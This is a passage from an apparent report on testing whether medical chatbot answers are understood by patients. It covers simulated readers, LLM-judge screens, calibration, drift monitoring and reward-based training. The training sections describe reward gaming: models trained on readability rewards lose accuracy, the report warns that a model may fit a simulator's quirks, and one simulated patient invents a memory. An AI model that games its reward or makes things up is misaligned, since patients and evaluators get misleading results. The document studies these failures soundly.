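The first of these results may be less bad than it looks. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so they were much more spread out than the real ones. If the standard deviation between scenarios were 50 points for simulated participants and 20 for real ones, a 10-point difference in the simulation would correspond to only 4 points in reality, even if the scores were perfectly correlated. The simulation may therefore have ranked the scenarios fairly well for choosing an action. This doesn't explain the result for naming conditions, although ten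 scenarios per chatbot are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between simulated and real scores there.

### Customers who cooperate too much

Simulated users are too easy to deal with outside medicine as well. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent in both cases.

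The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated customers tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Success with simulated customers therefore doesn't show that an agent can help people who leave out details or get annoyed.

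More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, nor were four models trained specifically to do so. The researchers also rewrote one prompt to ask for the human behavior they had observed. Some features became more realistic, but the overall match fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The experiment was small, so better prompts may exist.

The people in this study were role-playing too, and customer service differs from reading medical advice. But the same kind of cooperation would distort a comprehension test, because a simulated patient who reads every sentence, asks sensible questions and never gets impatient would make the chatbot's answers seem easier to understand than many real patients would find them.

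### Why ignorance is hard to simulate

A tester can keep a fact from a simulated reader by leaving it out of the input. This is much safer than telling the model to ignore the fact, as Zhang (2026) shows in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and the model plays a bystander who doesn't speak Spanish. When asked what the mechanics said, one model replied that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

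Zhang tested 11 fairly small open models on 288 such scenes, changing the hidden fact to measure lucky guesses. The models revealed speech their character could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech their character could not hear 72 points more often. When asked separately, most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive, but they failed to act on it.

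Newer commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 almost never revealed the hidden fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revealed it in at least a quarter of cases with little reasoning, but more reasoning cut its rate from 26 points to 3 in one of the two language conditions. Some good results were fragile. Changing the input format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 points. When Zhang gave the models only what the character could perceive, they stopped revealing the hidden fact.

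Comprehension tests that use a language model as the reader can't reproduce most of a patient's ignorance by removing information from the input. DischargeBench can remove a patient's diagnosis from the instructions, but it can't remove Llama 3.3's knowledge of what "anticoagulant" means or what warfarin is for. The model learned those things in training and uses them to interpret every sentence.

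Telling a model that it has never heard of something changes what it says it knows more than how it rates that thing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*. They paired obscure real products and organizations with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The people the models simulated always denied knowing a real item when told they had never heard of it. Yet on a seven-point scale they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented counterparts, and household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points lower.

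These differences are modest. Lee and colleagues did not compare the models with people, who might also prefer a name that looks real. But the result means a tester can't confirm that a simulated patient doesn't know a term by asking, "Do you know what an INR is?" The model can answer "no" and still use information about the INR in its next reply.

Misconceptions are even harder to imitate than missing knowledge. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) assigned simulated students a false belief and then gave them feedback. A real student should respond more to feedback that addresses the mistake than to feedback about something else. The simulated students responded almost equally to both, apparently because they dropped the assigned belief and solved the problem again. A simulated patient told to think that "bleed" means cuts and nosebleeds may likewise drop that belief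 as soon as the chatbot mentions bleeding, and the chatbot will seem to have corrected the misconception.

There may be technical remedies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that models struggle to "unknow" things, but notes that models without the usual chatbot training can reproduce mistakes typical of real people. It proposes using a second model to estimate how likely a given person is to know a fact, and to reject some replies that use it. This could work if the estimates were accurate, which would require data on what real patients know.

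### Why sounding like a patient is not enough

Developers often defend simulated patients by showing that they seem realistic. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang, 2026), people trying to identify the replies of 44 simulated patients did worse than chance, although these replies were more formal and less emotionally varied than real ones. For DischargeBench, two emergency physicians talked with 48 simulated patients and agreed at least 91% of the time that each trait came across properly.

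On education and health literacy, the physicians in DischargeBench rated only whether the simulated patient's *use of language* fitted the role. Physicians are good judges of whether someone talks like a worried patient with little schooling, but a simulated patient can say "my chest feels heavy" instead of "chest tightness" and still understand every instruction. To judge whether its understanding was realistic, the physicians would have to know which sentences real patients with that background misread, and the studies of doctors' ordinary phrases suggest that such misreadings often go unnoticed.

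When a simulated patient misunderstands something, the mistake may come from the script. DischargeBench's instructions say that a patient with a high school education follows "twice daily" but may miss "with food". If the patient then forgets to take a tablet with food, the mistake reflects what the researchers expected and gives the tester no new evidence about how clear the chatbot was. Unscripted errors would be more interesting, but they could be mistakes by the model playing the patient.

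### What simulation is good for

Simulated readers are still useful for finding omissions with little effort, because even a model with the whole text and broad medical knowledge can't report a follow-up appointment that the chatbot never mentioned. In DischargeBench, comprehension closely matched topic coverage, which suggests that many of the problems it detects are omissions. A hospital could fix these before asking any patient to read the answer.

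Simulation can also expose a chatbot to difficult conversations that would be slow to arrange with people. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly and measured how much worse medical chatbots did. Scores fell by 15 to 17 points for three models with about 70 billion parameters and by 22 to 25 points for three much smaller models. Real patients may be confusing in other ways, but a chatbot that fails this test probably isn't ready for them.

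Tests with simulated readers are most reliable when the reader fails. If a model that can define warfarin can't work out from an answer what to take for pain, most patients probably can't either. Success is much weaker evidence that patients would understand the answer, because the model may be using medical knowledge they lack.

The more ambitious claim is that simulation can rank systems, so that only the best few need testing on people. Inflated scores don't rule this out. If simulated readers scored every chatbot 20 points too high, the order would still be right. The order changes only if the inflation differs between chatbots, and GPT-4's mistakes about long summaries suggest one way this could happen:

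| Invented example | Simulated comprehension | Real comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A: long, complete answers | 90% | 60% |
| Chatbot B: shorter answers with the main points | 80% | 75% |

The simulated readers take in all of chatbot A's long answers, while real patients give up halfway. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore choose A, even though patients understand its answers less well.

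### How to test the ranking

To show that simulated readers rank chatbots correctly, researchers have to test the same chatbots, topics and questions with simulated and real readers and compare the two rankings. The Oxford trial comes closest, but it mainly compared scenarios, and its three chatbots are too few to test a ranking. Even DischargeBench's eight would be few. If their simulated and real scores correlated at 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from 0.22 to 0.96. With 20 chatbots, it would run from 0.55 to 0.92.

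The chatbots also have to be similar in quality, because a hospital usually chooses between several good systems. The researchers should report the ranking separately for readers with low and high health literacy. They should also check whether simulated readers rank the chatbots better than a checklist of topics does, since a checklist is easier to run and understand.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers would report whether the ranking of systems and the main conclusions stayed the same. If they adjusted the simulation to match one group of people, they would have to test it on another.

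Replications need current models in both roles. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's chatbots are much better at medicine and may be better at asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. In the trial by Chan and colleagues, people understood more after a session with GPT-5.2 than after reading a Cochrane summary, which is one reason to expect improvement. But Bean and colleagues warn that better benchmark scores may not lead to better results for users.

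A new trial could test current chatbots and one from 2024 with real people, and use both GPT-4o and a current model to simulate participants. If real people did better with the newer chatbots, that would show that the advice had improved. If the current model's simulated participants came closer to the real ones than GPT-4o's did, with the same chatbots and scenarios, that would show that the simulation had improved. Quite possibly only the advice will improve, because a model with more medical knowledge has more to leave out when it plays a patient.

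## Combining the methods into one validation

A hospital that runs a chatbot for patients and pharmacists can't test every answer on readers, and methods that don't involve readers can't replace those tests. But the hospital can use these other methods to hold back some of the bad answers, and test with a sample of real readers to estimate how many still get through. The procedure below is for a chatbot that answers single questions about medicines.

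### Eight stages

The hospital starts by writing down what it wants to be able to claim. For patients, the claim might be that when an adult asks its chatbot a question in English about a medicine, at least 90% of the chatbot's answers are clear enough for 80% of patients to understand each key message. An answer that isn't clear enough is a misfit. The hospital needs a separate claim for pharmacists, about how often they make the right decision after reading an answer.

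The costs in the table are invented, for a test based on 1,000 answers to patients.

| Stage | Cost | What it can rule out | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | A few meetings | Changing the target after seeing the results | None |
| 2. Sample real questions | A week, plus privacy approval | A test made up of easy, tidy questions | Later results apply to questions like these |
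| 3. Check accuracy | 50 hours of a pharmacist's time for 300 answers | Frequent serious errors | At most 1% of answers have serious errors, if the 300 have none |
| 4. Run automated screens | An afternoon | Missing key messages, very unsuitable style | None about comprehension |
| 5. Test a calibration set on readers | 800 patients, 800 more who read poorly, 50 pharmacists | Widespread misunderstanding | How well each group understands the answers |
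| 6. Set cutoffs | A few days of analysis | A cutoff that looked good only by luck | How many misfits the screen lets through |
| 7. Release | Staff to handle flagged answers and complaints | Common problems that the test missed | The answers suit the tested audiences, for this version only |
| 8. Retest | 200 readers a month | A large fall in comprehension | The earlier claim still holds |

The 300 answers the pharmacist checks should include every answer that readers will see. For stage 5, the hospital draws 200 of the 1,000 answers at random and has 20 patients read each one. If each patient reads five answers on different topics, this takes 800 patients, and testing weak readers as a separate group takes 800 more. Few hospitals could afford this alone, so it makes more sense for the chatbot's developer to run the test, or for several hospitals using the same version to share it.

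Pharmacists are harder to recruit. Fifty pharmacists who each decide ten cases provide 500 decisions, enough to estimate how often pharmacists decide correctly with the chatbot's help. But if those decisions are spread over 100 answers, each answer gets only five, which is too few to tell which answers are misfits. So the hospital can make a claim about pharmacists' average performance, but it can't set a reliable cutoff for individual answers.

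The two audiences also need different screens. For patients, the hospital might block answers above grade 10 on Flesch–Kincaid and have a language model check for unexplained terms. A grade limit would be useless for answers for pharmacists, so the hospital might instead check those for missing doses, missing monitoring advice, and long explanations of basic facts.

The hospital has to calibrate the version of the screen that will run after release. During the test, a model can compare each answer with key messages a pharmacist wrote, but nobody will have written any for the new questions patients ask after release. The live screen would have to take the key messages from an approved medical source, and it may do this less well than a pharmacist.

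### What the screen lets through

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of the 1,000 answers are misfits for patients, and that the screen flags 70% of the misfits and passes 80% of the 900 good answers. It would then flag 70 misfits and 180 good answers, or 250 in all. It would pass the other 750, including 30 misfits.

The screen has lowered the share of misfits from 10% to 4%, but reviewing the flagged answers takes time. If a pharmacist spends ten minutes on each of the 250, the review takes 42 hours, including 30 hours on answers that were fine. After release, patients won't wait for a pharmacist to review a flagged answer, so the chatbot might have to tell them to phone the pharmacy instead. If false alarms made it do this too often, the chatbot would be useless.

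Now suppose that weak readers also misunderstand another 100 answers, and the screen flags only ten of them. The 100 answers might use everyday words in a medical sense, which the screen doesn't detect.

| Readers | Misfits | Caught by the screen | Missed | Misfits among the 750 passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 70 (70%) | 30 | 4% |
| Weak readers | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 | 16% |

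The hospital's claim holds for patients as a whole but fails for weak readers. The screen's results don't show this, because it flags the same 250 answers for every reader. The hospital can find the problem only by testing weak readers and reporting their results separately. Even if weak readers had only 100 misfits, a screen that caught 40% of them would miss 60 instead of 30.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to work back from the share of flagged answers to the true share of misfits:

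true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of misfits that the screen catches, and specificity is the share of good answers that it clears. For patients as a whole, the estimated share of misfits is (0.25 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 10%, which is correct. But if the hospital uses the same error rates for weak readers, it will again get 10%, although the true share is 20%.

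The correction can also be less precise than ignoring the screen. With 200 answers tested on readers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points in this example, compared with about 2 points for simply counting the misfits among those answers. When 10% of answers are misfits, a screen needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 93% before the correction becomes more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat direct human evaluation. The screen is therefore useful for deciding which answers to hold back, but the hospital should rely on readers to estimate how many misfits there are.

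Even 200 answers leave a lot of uncertainty. The hospital would expect to find about 20 misfits, 14 of them flagged, so the 95% confidence interval for the screen's sensitivity would run from 48% to 85%. Among the 150 passed answers, it would expect six misfits, or 4%, with an interval from 2% to 8%. Because the upper end is below 10%, this would support the hospital's claim for patients as a whole. The real uncertainty is greater than these intervals show, since 20 readers can still misclassify an answer.

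### Changes that void a calibration

A screen's error rates apply only to the conditions in which the hospital measured them. Six changes are important enough to require a new test:

| Change | Why the old error rates may be wrong |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | The answers have a different style, which a model judge may reward or penalize for its own sake |
| New topic | A screen tested on painkillers may miss confusing arithmetic in advice about insulin |
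| New language | Readability formulas and word lists don't carry over |
| Longer answers | Patients may stop reading halfway, while a model processes everything |
| New audience | Parents giving medicine to a child need different key messages, and dentists know different things from pharmacists |
| Conversation instead of single answers | Patients may leave out symptoms or lose track of earlier advice, so the whole conversation has to be tested |

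In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured what happens when testers move a calibration from one task to another. Language models estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers adjusted these estimates using answers already known to be right or wrong. Adjustments fitted on a different task, such as mathematics instead of reading, had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for adjustments fitted on only 16 answers from the new task.

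Automatic rules decided which answers were correct, and most of the judges were small models, so these rates may not apply to a hospital's screen. But the study is still a good reason to collect at least a few fresh results after a change. Afrin and Shihab also point out that a judge can keep ranking answers correctly while the meaning of its scores changes. A cutoff of 4 out of 5 might then let through many more misfits, even though answers that score 5 are still better than answers that score 4.

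In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a check that takes less work than a full recalibration. After a change, the tester collects about 50 to 200 new results and compares them with the old calibration's predictions. If the average difference is close to zero, the tester keeps the calibration. Otherwise, the tester recalibrates or makes no claim about how good the answers are.

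In their experiment, five versions of a chatbot answered the same prompts. The calibration from one version worked for three others. It failed for the fifth, which they had told to give unhelpful answers, and overestimated that version's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital therefore can't assume that its calibration is safe just because patients are asking the same things as before.

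This experiment used GPT-5 in place of human raters, so it doesn't show how well the check works with patients. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If the old calibration underestimates strong readers' understanding by 10 points and overestimates weak readers' understanding by 10 points, the errors will average to zero in a test on equal numbers of both. The hospital should run the check on each group separately.

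### Detecting drift

A system can also change without the hospital's involvement, for example when the developer updates the model or patients start asking about a new drug. The share of flagged answers is easy to monitor, and a sudden jump is worth investigating. But a steady share doesn't show that the answers still fit their readers, since the screen can miss new kinds of misfit.

A small monthly reader test is more reliable. Suppose that patients understood 85% of key messages when the hospital released the chatbot. Each month, 200 new patients each read a different recent answer and reply to one question about it. The standard error is

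√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

so the hospital could investigate whenever the score falls below 80%, two standard errors under the starting point. If comprehension has really dropped to 75%, the test will detect it in the first month about 95% of the time. If it has dropped to 80%, the chance is only about half each month, but rises to almost 90% over three months. Averaging three months of results also helps with small declines, because the standard error falls to about 1.5 points.

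Landesberg and Narayan likewise recommend spreading a fixed number of human ratings over many answers. But one reader per answer is too few to identify the misfits, so when the monthly test score drops, the hospital has to test the suspect answers on more people.

Each month, the hospital could put a set of questions to the current system, half from a fixed list and half from recent patient questions. If the score falls only on the recent questions, patients are probably asking harder ones. If it falls on the fixed list too, the system's answers have probably become less clear. The mix of strong and weak readers has to stay the same from month to month, or a change in who takes part will look like drift.

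### When the measure becomes the training target

Developers can also use these measures to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a formula or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then learns whatever raises the score, including things that don't help readers.

One example is the reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026). It gives points for length up to 50 words, a high proportion of different words and at least one sentence-ending punctuation mark, and subtracts points for answers under five words. The paper acknowledges that the reward doesn't measure medical correctness or safety and relies on earlier training for the facts. Like a readability formula, the reward would give the ibuprofen answer the same score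 if the two painkillers were swapped.

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more serious reward. The researchers collected 533 health questions with answers from 27 public sources and had experts review them. They asked 25 language models to answer at a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6 without medical terms, and most missed the target. Across four types of question, average grades ranged from 4.3 to 5.6 for GPT-4o and from 7.7 to 9.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

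The researchers measured accuracy by giving each answer to GPT-4o-mini and having it use the answer to choose an option in a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to choose wrongly if the answer left out the relevant fact.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models with this reward:

reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × share of medical terms + γ × trivial)

Here "trivial" is 1 for an answer with no real content and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The table shows results for two of the models, trained with the method that removed the most medical terms. The grades are for questions asking for advice, such as how to quit smoking.

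| Model | Version | Grade, advice questions | Accuracy, advice questions | Accuracy, all 533 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 7.6 | 72% | 76% |
| | Asked for grade 6 | 5.2 | 73% | 78% |
| | Trained with the reward | 5.4 | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 7.9 | 86% | 85% |
| | Asked for grade 6 | 3.6 | 70% | 74% |
| | Trained with the reward | 5.3 | 75% | 80% |

Training made both models' answers simpler and less accurate than the originals. For example, one trained model's answer about cholesterol drugs mentioned statins by name but merged the other drug classes into one vague sentence. The reward did not favor keeping the names of those classes, since each counts as a medical term.

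Qwen's results show that training does not always cause the loss. The trained model was more accurate than the untrained model when the researchers asked the latter to write at grade 6, apparently because the untrained model then wrote far too simply. The training reward, by contrast, penalized answers below grade 6 as well as above it.

No patients read these answers, so the study didn't measure how many people understood them or how much harm the omissions would do. A patient might learn more from a simple answer with four facts than from a dense one with six, but the reward couldn't account for whether the missing facts were important. If it were based on reading grade alone, it would also score the false advice to take ibuprofen with food above the correct answer.

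### Training on simulated understanding

Rewarding a chatbot for comprehension should work better than rewarding it for readability, if the comprehension is real. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot, NoteAid-Chatbot, to explain discharge notes. They first trained it on conversations that GPT-4o-mini had written about 8,000 invented patients. The chatbot then practiced with GPT-4o-mini, which played a patient and took a multiple-choice quiz after each conversation. The reward was the share of questions the simulated patient got right.

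The chatbot's messages became shorter, and their average Flesch–Kincaid grade was 7.2, compared with 10.8 for the same model before any of this training. To test it on people, the researchers had 13 students each spend 15 minutes learning about a real patient's discharge note by text chat, without seeing the note, and then take a quiz.

| Who explained the note | Students | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
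| Another person without expertise | 5 | 65% |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 72% |
| An expert | 4 | 75% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did better than the non-experts, but they say the groups were too small for a significance test. With eight to ten questions per quiz, the chatbot's lead is two or three correct answers across four students. The students also scored well on a health literacy test and were learning about someone else's illness, so their results are weak evidence of how well worried patients who read poorly would understand the answers.

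The test also can't show that the reward worked. No students used the version of the chatbot from before the reinforcement learning, so any benefit may have come entirely from the training on written conversations. To find out, the researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the two versions and give everyone the same quiz.

Some of the trained chatbot's messages were barely readable. It told one simulated patient to watch for something that "isn't feeling fatigued anymore quickly enough within those first few weeks." In another conversation, it asked why methotrexate, a drug for cancer and arthritis, was no longer on the patient's list. The note mentioned methadone, an opioid, but not methotrexate. A real patient might have been confused or alarmed, but the simulated one made up a memory of stopping methotrexate because of side effects. If the quiz has no question about methotrexate,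 the reward won't penalize the error.

A simulated reader based on real data may be a better target. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors by rewarding advice that led a simulated student to a better move. In a study with human experts, the tutor trained with a simulator fitted to real students' records did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Chess is an unusually easy case because a chess program can score every move, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to score what a patient will do with advice about warfarin.

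### Keeping the final reader test out of training

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) used a simulated reader to train a model to write science news that people learn from, then tested the model on people. They fitted the simulated reader to the answers of 30 students and used it to choose which articles to train the model on. In the final test, people answered questions before and after reading articles by the new model or by the strongest automated alternative.

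The main measure was normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that readers achieved:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

It averaged 0.777 for the new model and 0.719 for the alternative (p = 0.048). The raw gains, 45.7 and 44.6 percentage points, did not differ significantly, so the improvement is modest and depends on the measure. Simulated and human gains were also only weakly correlated across topics. Soós and colleagues needed the human test to know how far to trust the simulator. They also warn that using its score directly as a reward could make a model fit the particular questions or quirks of the simulator.

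The hospital's developer can train on readability scores, model judges, simulated readers and even some results from real patients. But the final test needs patients, answers and comprehension questions that were not used in training, and someone outside the development team should keep the questions.

Choosing between versions counts as training too. Suppose a developer gives ten equally good versions the final test, each with 200 new readers, and keeps the one with the highest score. With a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the winner will score about 4 points above its true level on average, by luck. The developer should choose the version using other data and then run the final test once. If the chatbot fails, the developer can study the results to improve it, but those questions then become training data, and the next final test needs new ones.
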